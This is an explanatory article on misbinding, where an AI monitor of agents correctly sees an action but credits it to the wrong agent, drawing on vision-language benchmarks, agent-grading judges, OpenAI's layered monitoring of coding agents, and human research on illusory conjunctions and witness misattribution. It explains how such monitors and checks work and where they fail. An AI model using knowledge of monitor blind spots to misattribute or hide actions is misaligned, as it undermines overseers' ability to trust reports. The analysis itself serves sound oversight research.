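# Misbinding in AI monitors: when a model sees the action but credits the wrong agent

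## What is misbinding, and why does it matter for an AI monitor?

Misbinding is an error in which an observer perceives the contents of a scene correctly but attaches one of them to the wrong person or thing. For example, a witness sees a woman in a red coat beside a man in a blue one, and later describes the man's coat as red. Psychologists have studied misbinding in human perception and memory for decades, and researchers now look for it in AI models too. It matters for AI monitors, which are models that review a record of behaviour and report who did what, or whether anyone broke a rule. A report that attributes a real act to the wrong agent can do more harm than no report at all. Most of the evidence on how often models misbind comes from benchmarks, in which researchers put a fixed set of test questions to general-purpose models, and little comes from monitors in use.

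In November 2018, a public screen used to shame jaywalkers in Ningbo, China, displayed the face of Dong Mingzhu, who chairs the appliance maker Gree Electric. Text on the screen accused her of having just crossed on a red light, according to Shen in *Facial recognition camera catches top businesswoman "jaywalking"*. Dong was not there, but a camera had picked up her face from an advertisement on the side of a bus driving through the intersection. Tang (2018) reported that local police explained the mistake on the social network Weibo. The police also deleted the snapshot and promised an upgrade to reduce false recognitions, according to Li in *Facial recognition snares China’s air con queen Dong Mingzhu for jaywalking*.

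The Ningbo machine was a face-recognition system, which finds faces in a camera image and matches them against a database of known faces. It was not a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video together with text and answers in text. The system correctly identified Dong's face in the picture, but it treated a printed face as a pedestrian's. None of the three news reports mentions an actual pedestrian whose offence was attributed to Dong, so the incident resembles misbinding but is not a clear case, which would require both the person who acted and the person wrongly credited to be present. *InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for misbinding in VLMs, cites Ningbo with much the same reservation.

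### Two agents and one folder

Suppose two AI agents, A and B, share a desktop, each working in its own window. (An AI agent is a program in which a model carries out a task by itself, in this case by clicking, typing and opening files.) Agent B opens a folder named Invoices, reads its contents and closes it. A minute later, agent A deletes the folder. A monitor reviews the record and reports that agent B deleted Invoices.

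Binding is keeping track of which features, actions or words belong to which entity. An entity is anything a monitor may have to tell apart from others of its kind, such as a person, a speaker, an AI agent, an account, a window or an object. Misbinding means attaching a feature or action that is really present to the wrong entity, which is also present. Misattribution is the kind of misbinding in which an action or remark is credited to the wrong agent or speaker, as happened with the monitor on the shared desktop.

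The monitor could have made other kinds of error. Xu and colleagues distinguish four in models that read photographs, and the same four apply to the case of the two agents.

| Error | The monitor's report | Is everything in the report also in the record? | Is the deletion in the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing the action | B read Invoices. | Yes | No |
| Misreading the action | A renamed Invoices; B read it. | No, nobody renamed anything | No |
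| Inventing an action | A deleted Invoices; B read it and e-mailed it to a stranger. | No, nobody sent an e-mail | Yes |
| Crediting the wrong agent | B deleted Invoices; A read it. | Yes | Yes |

The two right-hand columns correspond to two checks a developer might run on a monitor's reports. In a presence check, the developer looks up every reported agent, file and action in the record and objects if any is missing. This exposes the invented e-mail and the renaming. In a completeness check, the developer looks for the important event in the report. This exposes the missed deletion, but neither check exposes the misattribution.

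The false report passes because neither check tests which agent is paired with which action. Written as pairs, the record is {(A, deleted), (B, read)} and the false report is {(B, deleted), (A, read)}. Both contain the same agents, {A, B}, and the same actions, {deleted, read}. The number of false reports that pass grows quickly with the number of agents. If *n* agents each did a different thing, there are *n*! ways to match agents to actions, and all of them would pass, though only one is true. With six agents, a presence check cannot distinguish the true report from 719 false ones. Catching the error requires comparing whole pairs, and for that the developer needs an independent source of information about who did what.

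Presence checks of this sort are standard in research on VLMs, where invented content is usually called hallucination. Xu and colleagues point to CHAIR, which identifies objects in a caption that are absent from the picture, and POPE, which tests whether a model can tell which objects are there. Both help catch invented content, but neither can detect that an answer has assigned something to the wrong owner if every object and colour it mentions is visible somewhere in the image.

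Measuring misbinding requires knowing the properties of every entity in the scene, including those the test does not ask about. Xu and colleagues define misbinding for a group of entities of the same kind, *e*₁ to *e*ₙ, with properties *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, and a question about one of them, the target *e*ₜ. A wrong answer counts as misbinding only if it equals *a*ⱼ, the property of another member of the group. The misbinding rate is the share of all questions that a model answers with a property of another visible entity. In their test of seven general-purpose VLMs on still photographs, it ranged from about 6 to 34 per cent.

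This definition can count other mistakes as misbinding. If a model misjudges a blue cup as red and the next cup happens to be red, the scoring records a transfer that never took place. A guess can have the same effect. It therefore helps to separate two kinds of wrong answer. A conjunction error combines features or actions that were all shown, but not together. A feature error names something not shown at all, such as a green cup where no cup was green. Feature errors give an estimate of how often the model guesses or misreads. Conjunction errors are good evidence of misbinding only when there are more of them than such mistakes would produce by chance.

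The distinction matters because the errors call for different repairs. Xu and colleagues match invention with methods that suppress hallucination, failed recognition with better visual features, and wrong ownership with better separation of the entities. They also recall the fatal 2018 crash of a developmental self-driving car in Tempe. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's system repeatedly changed its classification of the pedestrian. This was a recognition failure, so better recognition might have helped, but it would do little for a monitor that has already recognised the folder, the deletion and both agents.

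Misattribution also does more harm than an error count would suggest, because each instance combines two mistakes, a false accusation against B and a clean record for A. Yet a summary that counts incidents would still be correct, since one deletion happened and the monitor reported one deletion.

### What the model receives

Before a VLM processes a screenshot, software cuts the image into a grid of small squares, called patches, rather than into windows and folders. An image encoder, a neural network trained on pictures, turns each patch into a vector. This is a long list of numbers that describes what the patch contains and, because the encoder mixes information between patches, some of its surroundings. In most designs, a smaller network then converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model reads the vectors from the image and the question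 as a single sequence, and writes its answer a piece of a word at a time.

LLaVA-1.5, released in 2023, is the oldest model that Xu and colleagues tested. It divides a picture of 336 by 336 pixels into patches 14 pixels wide and turns each patch into a vector, for a total of 576 vectors (24 by 24). Most text on a desktop would be illegible at that size. Newer models keep more pixels. A model that uses one vector for every square of 28 by 28 pixels needs about 2,600 vectors for a full-HD screenshot.

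In that sequence, a few vectors hold the title bar with the agent's name, others hold the folder icon, and others hold the box that confirms the deletion, but none is labeled as part of agent A's window. Order in the sequence also doesn't match distance on the screen, since two patches that touch vertically are a whole row apart in the sequence. The model has to use the content of the patches and information about their position to work out that this title bar, box and folder belong together. It can recognize every part correctly and still group them wrongly.

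A monitor of computer use typically gets a long series of such images. The Youtu-Agent Team's *CUARewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that grade computer-use agents, gives the record a compact form:

T = {*q*, *o*₁, (*r*₁, *a*₁), *o*₂, (*r*₂, *a*₂), …, *o*ₙ}

Here *q* is the user's instruction, each *o* is one screenshot, each *r* is the agent's stated reasoning and each *a* is the action it took. The formula has no term for who acted because a single agent performed every step. On the shared desktop, each step would need one more entry, naming A or B. If the recording software logs that name, the monitor only has to copy it correctly into its report. Otherwise, the monitor must infer it from the screenshots, perhaps from which window was in front or where the cursor was. Often no screenshot captures the action itself. Invoices is there in one screenshot and gone in the next, and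 both agents' windows are open in both.

Video has the same problem at shorter intervals. VLMs generally sample still frames and turn each one into vectors as they would a photograph, with some indication of its time or order. If an action happens between two sampled frames, the model sees only its result. The model must also recognise the same figure from one frame to the next, or it will credit the action to whoever now stands in that place.

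A monitor that reads a transcript has only text to work from, and each message or command is usually labeled with its author's name. Copying that label isn't always enough to bind an action to the right agent, because a message can describe what another agent did. If agent B writes, "Invoices is gone now, as we agreed," about something agent A did, the message is still labeled with B's name.

### Present uses

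Grading is the best-documented job for such reviewers. Computer-use agents attempt far more tasks than people can check, and each task needs its own script to verify the result, so developers have a model decide from the record whether the agent succeeded. According to *CUARewardBench*, developers use these verdicts to train agents in two ways. They filter recorded runs so that a new agent learns only from those judged successful, and they use the verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning, where an agent improves by trial and error.

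The records can be very long. In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,373 grading tasks from 166 hours of screen recordings that people made on Windows, Linux and macOS. The median task has 121 steps. Some of the judges they tested received the whole record at once, with up to 300 screenshots and the actions between them, which would come to about 780,000 vectors at the resolution above. Others worked as agents and used tools to open the screenshots they wanted. The best judge reached 80.9 per cent balanced accuracy on the harder tasks, where always giving the same verdict would score 50. Each record covers a single agent, so no judge could name the wrong one, but a judge could still confuse other entities. For example, Lù and colleagues expect a judge to verify whether a sensitive file went to the intended recipients, which requires matching files to people.

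The other established use is oversight of agents inside the companies that build them. OpenAI had a monitoring system for its internal coding agents by March 2026. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a model that reviewed each session after it ended, read both the agent's tool use and its reasoning, and sent suspicious cases to people. In September, when it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it was deploying such monitoring broadly. OpenAI's fullest account, *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), followed in October and describes a layered system. The first layer consists of activation probes, which are small classifiers that work on a model's internal numerical state. After the probes come a reviewer model, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. The stated purpose is to let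 responders step in before an incident escalates.

Some of these monitors can also intervene. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes one that follows all of an agent's work, can pause the session, and alerts the user, who decides whether the work continues. With only one agent in the session, the monitor can't pause the wrong one. If a monitor with the same power watched the shared desktop and made the mistake in the example, it would pause agent B, which had only read the folder, and leave agent A free to delete another folder.

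## When do people see the features of one object on another?

People seldom notice a colour or shape on the wrong object in daily life, but psychologists can reliably produce the error in the laboratory. It happens when objects sit close together away from the centre of gaze, when a second task occupies the viewer during a very brief display, when objects follow one another too fast, or when viewers answer from memory. Psychologists agree much less about the cause, and most of the debate concerns a 1980 theory that binding depends on attention. The experiments use letters, digits and simple shapes rather than people and their actions, and they do not establish whether AI models fail in the same conditions.

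### Feature integration theory

In *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, Treisman and Gelade (1980) proposed that the visual system registers features before it identifies objects. They distinguished dimensions, such as colour and orientation, from features, which are particular values on a dimension, such as red and vertical. On their account, the visual system codes each dimension separately, automatically and across the whole scene at once. This early stage can establish that something is red and something is vertical, but not that the red thing is the vertical one. Attention, which they called the "glue", has to move from one location to the next, combining the features at each into a single object.

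Their first test was visual search. Six people looked for a green T among brown Ts and green Xs, so they could not identify the target by colour or shape alone. In another condition, the background letters were the same but the target was any blue letter or any S, so a single feature was enough to identify it. The displays held 1, 5, 15 or 30 letters. In the search for the green T, each extra letter added about 60 milliseconds when there was no target, and a little under half of that when there was one. We would expect this if people check the letters one by one and stop at the target, because on average they find it halfway through. In the search for a blue letter or an S, each extra letter added only about 3 milliseconds when the target was there.

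If attention is needed to tie features to places, a viewer who has no time to attend should sometimes know what was there without knowing where. In *Visual Coding of Features and Objects*, Treisman describes an experiment in which people said whether a brief display contained an orange letter or an H, and where it was. When they misplaced the target by more than one position, they still named the right one around 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

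The theory also implies that features outside the focus of attention can recombine. People could then report an illusory conjunction, which combines features of two objects, such as a red X when the X was green and the O was red. Treisman and Gelade thought that knowledge of the world limits these errors, so people would be unlikely to see a blue sun in a yellow sky even when attending to something else. Such knowledge helps less with letters and coats, which can be any colour.

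### Brief displays and the digit task

Treisman and Schmidt (1982), in *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects*, tried to make people report the features of one object on another by showing them more than they could attend to. In one experiment, a row of coloured letters with a black digit at each end flashed up for about 200 milliseconds. Viewers had to report both digits first, which forced them to spread their attention across the row, and then any letters they had seen, with their colours. According to Treisman, they reported these illusory conjunctions on about a third of trials, nearly as often as they reported correct combinations. In related work, people reported dollar signs in displays that contained only the letter S and diagonal lines.

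*Intrusions into the shadow of attention* (Henderson and McClelland, 2020) describes another of the experiments, in which viewers saw four shapes in two rows, again between two digits. Each shape was a circle or a triangle, large or small, filled or hollow, and each had its own colour. Once the display had gone, a cue marked where one of the shapes had been, and viewers described that shape after reporting the digits. Conjunction errors, which here meant reporting features from one of the other three shapes, were more frequent than feature errors, but not in a companion experiment without the digits.

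The figure of one trial in three includes guesses and misperceptions, and a third experiment shows how much they matter. Prinzmetal (1981), in *Principles of feature integration in visual perception*, reports that Treisman and Schmidt asked viewers whether a particular letter, such as a red N, was among three coloured letters. Some displays without a red N contained a green N and a red X, so viewers could mistakenly combine the N with the red of the X. Others contained a green N and nothing red, so viewers could say yes only by misperceiving something. People wrongly said yes to 35 per cent of the first kind and 22 per cent of the second. Well over half of the false alarms on the first kind would probably have occurred without misbinding, so the evidence for illusory conjunctions is the 13-point difference.

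### Correcting for guesses

Later researchers built this comparison into a formula. Suppose a display contains two letters in different colours, and four colours are possible. A viewer who missed the target's colour and picks one of the four at random will be right 1/4 of the time. The guess will match the other letter's colour 1/4 of the time and an absent colour 1/2 of the time. Guessing therefore produces half as many conjunction errors as feature errors, which gives the estimate

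illusory conjunctions = conjunction errors − ½ × feature errors

If someone makes 18 conjunction errors and 12 feature errors in 100 trials, guessing accounts for 6 of the conjunction errors, half the number of feature errors, leaving 12. The factor of one half holds only for this design. With *k* possible colours and two on display, *k* − 2 colours are absent and the factor is 1/(*k* − 2). With ten possible colours and the same 12 feature errors, guessing would account for only 1.5 conjunction errors.

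The correction can reverse a comparison between two experiments. In a 1989 study by Cohen and Ivry, viewers made conjunction errors on 11.6 per cent of trials and named an absent colour on 16.3 per cent. When Henderson and McClelland later replicated the study, the figures were 7.9 and 5.9 per cent. The original study had more conjunction errors, but after the correction it had fewer illusory conjunctions, about 3.5 per cent against about 5 per cent in the replication.

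The formula assumes that people guess evenly among the colours, but they may not. When the two letters never share a colour, a viewer who has seen the other letter's colour can rule it out, so the formula subtracts too much. People also confuse some colours more often than others. *Effect of feature similarity on illusory conjunctions* (Ivry and Prinzmetal, 1991) points out that people are more likely to mistake a briefly shown green letter for blue than for red, which inflates the count of conjunction errors when the other letter is blue.

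To address the first problem, Ivry and Prinzmetal included trials in which both letters had the same colour. They found more conjunction errors between similar colours, such as green and blue, than between dissimilar ones. To address the second, they ran further experiments in which viewers identified the features almost perfectly, and similarity still raised the rate of conjunction errors. Treisman and Schmidt had found no effect of similarity, but they had tested a different question, whether a colour moves more readily between two objects of the same shape and size.

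### Is inattention the cause?

The strongest support for the theory in Treisman and Schmidt's work was that the errors disappeared when the digit task was removed. But Navon and Ehrlich (1995), in *Illusory conjunctions*, identified three other things that changed at the same time: how uncertain viewers were about where to look, how long the display lasted and how soon they could answer. In their own experiment, people searched for a probe, such as a shape in a certain colour, among three items, and some also had to compare two digits. Conjunction errors outnumbered feature errors whether or not there were digits to compare. Navon and Ehrlich concluded that the excess follows from the nature of the two errors and is not evidence about attention. This is plausible for a matching task, since a probe whose two features were both in the display resembles it more than a probe with one feature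 that was not.

Cohen and Ivry had already varied attention without removing the digits. Viewers knew in advance where two digits would appear and had to report them on every trial. The experimenters varied the position of two coloured letters, which could lie between the digits or outside them. According to Henderson and McClelland, illusory conjunctions occurred mainly when both letters lay between the digits, and were weak or absent otherwise. Memory load was the same throughout, so forgetting alone cannot explain the difference.

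There is other evidence that attention helps people bind features correctly. *The eye that binds* (Reuther, Chakravarthi and Hunt, 2019) describes an experiment in which Briand and Klein asked people whether a pair of letters included an R. The parts of P and Q can form an R, while those of P and B cannot. A cue near the letters, which drew attention to the right place, sped up answers more for P and Q than for P and B, as expected if attention keeps each letter's parts together. But an arrow at the centre of the screen had no such effect. Reuther and colleagues themselves tested whether rapid eye movements, which shift the whole image across the retina, disturb binding, and concluded that these movements do not.

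A 1995 experiment by Prinzmetal, Henderson and Ivry is harder to reconcile with the theory. They showed people a tight string of four letters in the upper right of the display. A white O stood at each end, and between them were a coloured O and a coloured target, which could be an X, T or L. People often gave the target the colour of the O. According to Henderson and McClelland, this happened with or without a demanding second task, and whether the string was visible for 150 milliseconds or for 15 seconds, which is ample time to attend to four letters.

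### Crowding

Henderson and McClelland argue that researchers had mixed up two kinds of error. One occurs between close neighbours and comes largely or entirely from crowding, the difficulty of recognising something in peripheral vision when other things are too close to it. Neighbours interfere when their distance from the target is less than roughly 40 to 70 per cent of the target's eccentricity, its distance from the point where the eyes are looking. For a letter 10 degrees from that point, this means anything within about 4 to 7 degrees of it.

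Most of the evidence for this explanation comes from Henderson's doctoral research, in which the errors between neighbouring letters behaved like crowding. They stopped when the letters were far enough apart, depended on how many other letters surrounded the target, and differed between the upper and lower halves of the visual field. Crowding also explains why extra time made no difference in the 1995 experiment.

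In *Demystifying visual awareness*, Rosenholtz (2020) proposes a model in which peripheral vision summarises whole regions rather than recording what is at each point. The model uses as many as 1,000 statistics for each region, and regions get larger with distance from the centre of gaze. The statistics can capture, for example, that horizontal edges tend to occur near vertical ones, without specifying which edge belongs to which shape. A viewer may therefore report a white vertical bar when the display contained only white horizontal bars and black vertical ones. Rosenholtz found that people make this error even while attending to the right place.

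Her results also weaken the original evidence from visual search. She and her colleagues measured how well people could tell crowded patches with a target from patches without one, and the scores predicted which searches would be slow. The extra 60 milliseconds per letter may therefore reflect how many times the eyes had to move closer, rather than attention binding one object at a time.

People are more likely to combine features of two objects in the same group, even when the distance between the objects is held constant. In an experiment by Prinzmetal, people looked for a plus sign among two rows of circles, some of which contained a vertical or a horizontal line. When the display had one vertical and one horizontal line, viewers reported a plus that wasn't there on 22 per cent of trials if the lines were in the same row, and on 15 per cent if they were in different rows. The lines were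 equally far apart and equally far from the centre of gaze in both cases. When the two lines had the same orientation and could not form a plus, false reports fell to 7 and 5 per cent. Ivry and Prinzmetal cite a similar effect in reading, where colours are more likely to move between letters in the same syllable than between letters in different ones.

### Errors between distant objects

The other kind of error in Henderson and McClelland's division occurs between objects too far apart to crowd each other, sometimes on opposite sides of the visual field. Researchers have typically found it only with brief displays, a second task and a mask (a pattern that replaces the display and cuts short its processing). Local interference cannot explain these errors, so they are the better test of feature integration theory.

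Henderson and McClelland ran five experiments on them, all based on Cohen and Ivry's design. Two white digits appeared at places that viewers knew in advance, one on each side of the centre. Two coloured letters, also one on each side, appeared 47 milliseconds later. One letter was always an O, which viewers were to ignore. The other was the target, which was at first an X or an F. In the first experiment, the letters stayed for about 130 milliseconds before the mask appeared.

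| Experiment | People | What viewers did | Estimated illusory conjunctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | Reported the digits, then the target's colour and identity | 5.1% |
| 2 | 17 | Ignored the digits and reported only the target | −0.9% |
| 3 | 18 | Reported the target, then the digits | 1.4% (not significant) |
| 4 | 17 | As in 1, with more trials and four possible target letters | 5.2% |
| 5 | 20 | Learned only after the display which to report first | 8.6% digits first, 5.4% target first |

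The digits had no effect when people could ignore them, which also counts against crowding, since crowding occurs whether or not people attend to the neighbours. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Henderson and McClelland halved the exposure and lowered the contrast in the second experiment to keep it as hard as the first.

In the third experiment, people may have remembered the target better because they reported it at once, or they may have given the digits less attention. Their digit accuracy fell from 92.5 to 83.1 per cent, which fits the second explanation. The fifth experiment separated the two explanations by not telling people which to report first until the display was over. People had to report the digits first on 80 per cent of trials, so the digits remained the priority. Illusory conjunctions still occurred when people reported the target first, so they cannot all be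 failures of memory. They were more common when people reported the digits first, which suggests that memory may contribute.

Most surprisingly, in the first experiment, with the digits near the centre, accuracy was 8.6 points lower when the target letter lay just inside a digit than when it lay just outside, although the inner position is closer to the centre of gaze. The estimated rate of illusory conjunctions was 4.2 points higher at the inner position. The position of the O made no significant difference in any of the five experiments. If attention worked like a spotlight that mixes whatever falls within it, the O's position should have mattered as much as the target's.

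Henderson and McClelland suggest instead that attending to a digit casts a "shadow" towards the centre of gaze. A target in the shadow loses its own colour more easily, and a colour from anywhere else can replace it. They conclude that people can normally bind the features of a few well-separated objects at the same time, but that binding breaks down when attention is heavily committed elsewhere. This account keeps a role for attention but drops the claim that people must attend to each object in turn. Henderson and McClelland used small samples, preregistered none of the experiments, and did not correct for the many comparisons between positions. But the effect of the target's position recurred in the fourth and fifth experiments, which makes it more credible than any single comparison.

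Rosenholtz raises a more general objection to experiments with two tasks. She proposes that people can only handle decisions of limited complexity, and doing two tasks at once means choosing among more possible answers. Two yes-or-no questions, for example, become one question with four answers. On this view, the second task causes errors without taking a special binding resource away from the first.

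In Henderson and McClelland's first experiment, two target letters and four colours allowed 8 possible answers. Adding two different digits between 1 and 4, in any order, raised the total to 48. This increase could explain why errors appeared with the digit task and disappeared without it. It does not explain the effect of position, because viewers faced the same 48 answers wherever the target appeared. A complete explanation would also need a factor that depends on position.

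### Errors over time

People can also mix up the features of objects that appear in the same place at different moments. In *Attention and feature binding in the temporal domain*, Zivony and Eimer (2024) showed 20 people streams of coloured letters and digits at ten per second. One character in each stream had a circle around it, and viewers reported its colour and identity. They chose from a grid that combined the features of the target, the character before it and the character after it. The grid also included one colour and one identity that had not appeared, to measure guessing.

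People got both features right on 48.2 per cent of trials. On 32.9 per cent, they combined one feature of the target with one from a neighbour. Few of these errors can be guesses. People chose the absent colour only 4 per cent of the time, so by guessing alone they would have chosen one of the two neighbours' colours about 8 per cent of the time. They actually chose one about 25 per cent of the time.

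Psychologists disagree about whether attention plays a part in this. Vul and Rich argued that people sample colour and identity independently from around the right moment. If so, someone who wrongly reports the identity of the preceding character should be no more likely to report that character's colour than the colour of the following one. Zivony and Eimer found that both features came from the same neighbour on 8.4 per cent of trials and from different neighbours on 4.3 per cent. They take this as a sign that detecting the circle triggers a burst of attention, lasting perhaps 150 to 250 milliseconds, which strengthens everything at that location. When the burst comes late, it strengthens the next character.

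Attention did not guarantee correct binding, since people mixed features of the target and a neighbour far more often than they reported all of a neighbour's features. Zivony and Eimer attribute this partly to processing speed, because people take longer to identify a character than to register its colour. People reported the right colour with a neighbour's identity on 21.1 per cent of trials, and the right identity with a neighbour's colour on 11.8 per cent.

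### Swap errors in working memory

Treisman and Gelade expected correctly bound features to separate again as memory fades. Research on working memory, which holds a few items for some seconds, has found errors of this kind even after long and easy displays. In a typical task, people see two arrows in different colours. After a delay, they see a single arrow in one of those colours and rotate it to the direction they remember. Sometimes they reproduce the direction of the other arrow, a mistake psychologists call a swap error.

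Because the answer is an angle, researchers can separate swaps from guesses and from imprecise memory. Fallon, Mattiesing and colleagues (2018), in *Ignoring versus updating in working memory reveal differential roles of attention*, used a model that Bays and colleagues published in 2009. For two arrows, the probability of answering with angle *x* is

*p*(*x*) = α *f*(*x* − *t*) + β *f*(*x* − *s*) + γ/360

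Here *t* is the direction of the arrow in question, *s* is that of the other arrow, and *f* is a bell-shaped curve that is narrower the more precise the memory is. The shares α, β and γ add up to 1, and β is the swap rate. Suppose the right answer is 45 degrees and the other arrow pointed to 160. Answers scattered around 45 widen *f*, answers clustered near 160 raise β, and answers spread evenly around the circle raise γ. The last term accounts for guessing, as feature errors do in the correction for guesses.

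Fallon and colleagues used the model to compare two ways of dealing with irrelevant information. They analysed data from 83 young adults, who saw two pairs of arrows, each for two seconds. In one condition, people had to remember the first pair and ignore the second. In the other, they had to replace the first pair in memory with the second. To allow for the longer delay after the first pair, each condition had a control with the same delay and no irrelevant arrows. Ignoring the second pair raised both the overall error and the rate of swaps, in which people mixed up the arrows' directions, but replacing the first pair raised neither.

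## When do people credit an action or a remark to the wrong person?

In a study that Buckhout published in 1974, a stranger staged an attack on a professor in front of 141 students at California State University, Hayward, who did not know it was an act. A bystander stood nearby. Seven weeks later, the witnesses tried to pick out the attacker from six photographs. *False recollection of the role played by an actor in an event* (Kersten, Earles and Upshaw, 2013) reports that 40 per cent chose the right person and 25 per cent, including the professor, chose the bystander. If those who missed the attacker had picked evenly among the other five photographs, 12 per cent would have chosen the bystander. The percentage alone can't show whether witnesses remembered the bystander's face from the scene or just found it more like the attacker's than the others were.

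Psychologists call this error unconscious transference when a witness attributes a criminal's actions to a familiar but innocent bystander. *Blame Conformity* (Thorley, 2015) describes two ways Ross and colleagues proposed it might happen. Witnesses may have no conscious memory of the bystander, but find the face familiar in a line-up and take that as a sign of guilt. Or they may remember both people and confuse the two memories. An experiment described in the Psychonomic Society's *The butler did it* supports the idea that people can mistake familiarity for guilt. People rated faces from "Sure Guilty" to "Sure Innocent", and any earlier exposure to a face made them more likely to rate the person guilty, whether or not the person was.

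These are mostly errors of memory. People in the experiments answered minutes, days or weeks after the event and could not go back to check, whereas a monitor can often consult the record while it writes its report. All of the evidence comes from human volunteers rather than AI models.

### Actors and actions

In a line-up, each witness gives one answer about one crime. To measure how often people mix up who did what, Kersten and colleagues showed many short clips of everyday activities to 32 adults aged 18 to 22 and 32 aged 60 to 87. Each clip lasted about six seconds and showed two women in different roles, such as one putting a jacket on the other or holding a dustpan for her. Each participant watched 48 clips with 96 different women, half of the clips once and half three times.

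About 12 minutes later, participants watched 60 test clips and said whether they had seen "this person play this role" before. Each clip showed two women, one of whom participants knew was new, so they only had to judge the other. If both original women had returned with their roles reversed, participants would have had two chances to notice the change. In the critical clips, participants had seen both the woman being judged and the role before, but not together. She took either her partner's role, so that the woman who had received the jacket now put it on someone, or a role from a different event. In other clips, a woman who had never appeared before took a familiar role.

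The table gives the percentage of test clips that people accepted. Only the first row shows correct answers.

| Woman and role in the test clip | Young adults, event seen once | Young adults, seen three times | Older adults, seen once | Older adults, seen three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same woman, same role | 55 | 71 | 55 | 69 |
| Same woman, her partner's role | 43 | 32 | 48 | 40 |
| Same woman, role from another event | 34 | 25 | 41 | 39 |
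| New woman, familiar role | 33 | 20 | 33 | 28 |

When both the woman and the role were new, young adults accepted 6 per cent of clips and older adults 4 per cent.

The last row of the table helps show how many of these errors are misbinding. Young adults who had seen an event once accepted a complete stranger in the role 33 per cent of the time. They had presumably remembered the action and forgotten who performed it, since they had no memory of the stranger. The figure was one point higher when the woman in the role had appeared in some other event, and ten points higher when she had been the partner in the same event. These percentages are rough, because each person saw only six clips of each kind for each level of repetition, but they suggest that much of the false recognition in young adults came from forgetting the actor rather than from crediting one remembered person's action to another.

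Researchers have proposed two rival explanations for the errors that remain. Reinitz and Hannigan attributed them to false recollection. When two people are present at once, a viewer holds both in working memory and may link one of them with the other's action, then later retrieve the faulty link and experience it as a real memory. Jones and Jacoby proposed that familiarity is enough. The person and the action both feel familiar, and a viewer who can't recall where each came from concludes that they belong together. If familiarity were the whole explanation, errors should be equally common whether or not the person and the action came from the same event, because both are equally familiar either way. False recollection should produce more errors when the two came from the same event, and people should make those errors with confidence.

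Kersten and colleagues found evidence for both false recollection and familiarity. Averaged over all participants, false recognition was 6 points higher for a partner's role than for a role from another event. Nearly all of that difference came from answers that people rated "absolutely sure", as false recollection predicts. But older adults accepted more mismatches of both kinds than young adults did, and their extra errors came with the lower ratings, "pretty sure" and "just guessing". This fits the familiarity account, since older people generally rely more on familiarity.

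The results on repetition fit the familiarity account less well. Seeing an event three times makes the people and actions more familiar, so under that account older adults in particular should have accepted more mismatches, but both they and the young adults accepted fewer. Kersten and colleagues think repetition helped people of both ages recall who had performed the action, which let them reject the wrong person.

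Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy after a single viewing. Young adults were absolutely sure they had seen what was shown for 18 per cent of the correct pairings and 15 per cent of the clips in which a woman had taken her partner's role. After three viewings, the figures were 41 and 15 per cent.

But a very strong sense of familiarity can also make people certain, so high confidence does not prove recollection. Kersten and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 152 students, who said after each "yes" whether they consciously recollected the woman in that role or only found the scene familiar. Students again accepted more clips with a partner's role than with a role from another event, and the whole difference was in answers they attributed to recollection. The difference was only 3 points and just reached significance (p = 0.043). The effect of being in the same event therefore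 appears real but small, at least with these clips.

Kersten and colleagues suggest that viewers stored both women and both roles but not which woman had which role, and compare this to the illusory conjunctions people report with colours and shapes. Wiseman also found the effect after a longer delay, in a thesis at Florida Atlantic University. Participants saw 18 continuous events, each showing four people who performed one action each, and returned a week later. They gave more false "yes" answers when the person and the action came from the same event.

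Viewers can confuse two people who never appear in the same scene. In experiments published in 2008, the same group, Kersten and colleagues, used clips with a single actor, such as someone cutting a string or stirring oatmeal. They reported that participants remembered the actors and the actions but had trouble remembering which went together. Older adults made more of these errors even when the researchers matched the two age groups on general memory performance, so poorer memory overall doesn't fully explain the difference.

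In *That's the man who did it, or was it a woman?* (2008), Earles and colleagues found that viewers credited actions to the wrong person more often when the actors were similar, but still did so frequently when one actor was a man and the other a woman. A visible difference between actors helps only if the viewer stored it in memory together with the action.

Performing an action can also make it harder to remember who else did it. Kersten, Earles and Brymer (2021), in *Effects of Age and Self-Performance on Memory*, asked people to perform some of the actions they had just watched. A week later, both young and older adults were worse at remembering which actor had done those actions than which actor had done the ones they only watched. Some people also falsely remembered performing actions they had only seen. The researchers infer that people store an action in much the same form whoever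 performs it, and have to link it to the performer separately.

It is less clear how far this applies to crimes. Kersten and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies found little sign of witnesses confusing the roles people played in an event. Those studies used purse snatchings or odd requests, such as someone asking for 20 dollars in quarters, and tested memory for fewer events and people than theirs. Kersten and colleagues suspect that an unusual action is easier to tie to the person who did it. If so, people will make most of these mistakes about routine actions that nobody thought worth noting at the time, such as who was in a room or who picked up a bag. But the number of events may matter just as much, and the studies differ in too many ways to separate the two explanations.

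### Another witness's account

Thorley tested whether a statement from another witness could shift blame from the person who committed a crime to someone beside her. He showed 168 adults a 71-second police training film in which a man approaches another man and two women sitting at a table in a pub. He sells a stolen camera to the woman with short dark hair and a white top. The other woman has long light brown hair and a grey top.

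After an unrelated five-minute video, participants read a statement by a fictional witness. Depending on the version, it said that the dark-haired woman, the light-haired woman, or only "one of the ladies" had bought the camera. Half the participants saw a photograph of the witness as a 21-year-old woman, and the other half saw one of her as an 82-year-old. A week later, participants answered ten questions about the film, including who bought the camera, and could reply "don't know" to any.

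When the statement blamed nobody, 7.1 per cent of participants in each age condition blamed the innocent woman. When the younger Smith blamed her, 42.9 per cent did, more than the 35.7 per cent who named the real buyer. The same false statement from the older Smith left the figure at 7.1 per cent. Each group had only 28 people, so 42.9 per cent is 12 people and 7.1 per cent is 2. The difference is large, but the estimate of its size is imprecise.

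Among people who read the neutral statement instead of a false one, between 75 and 82 per cent still named the right woman after a week. Participants did much worse with Kersten's 48 clips after 12 minutes, although the tests are not directly comparable. A single scene with one important action and three possible buyers gives people less to mix up.

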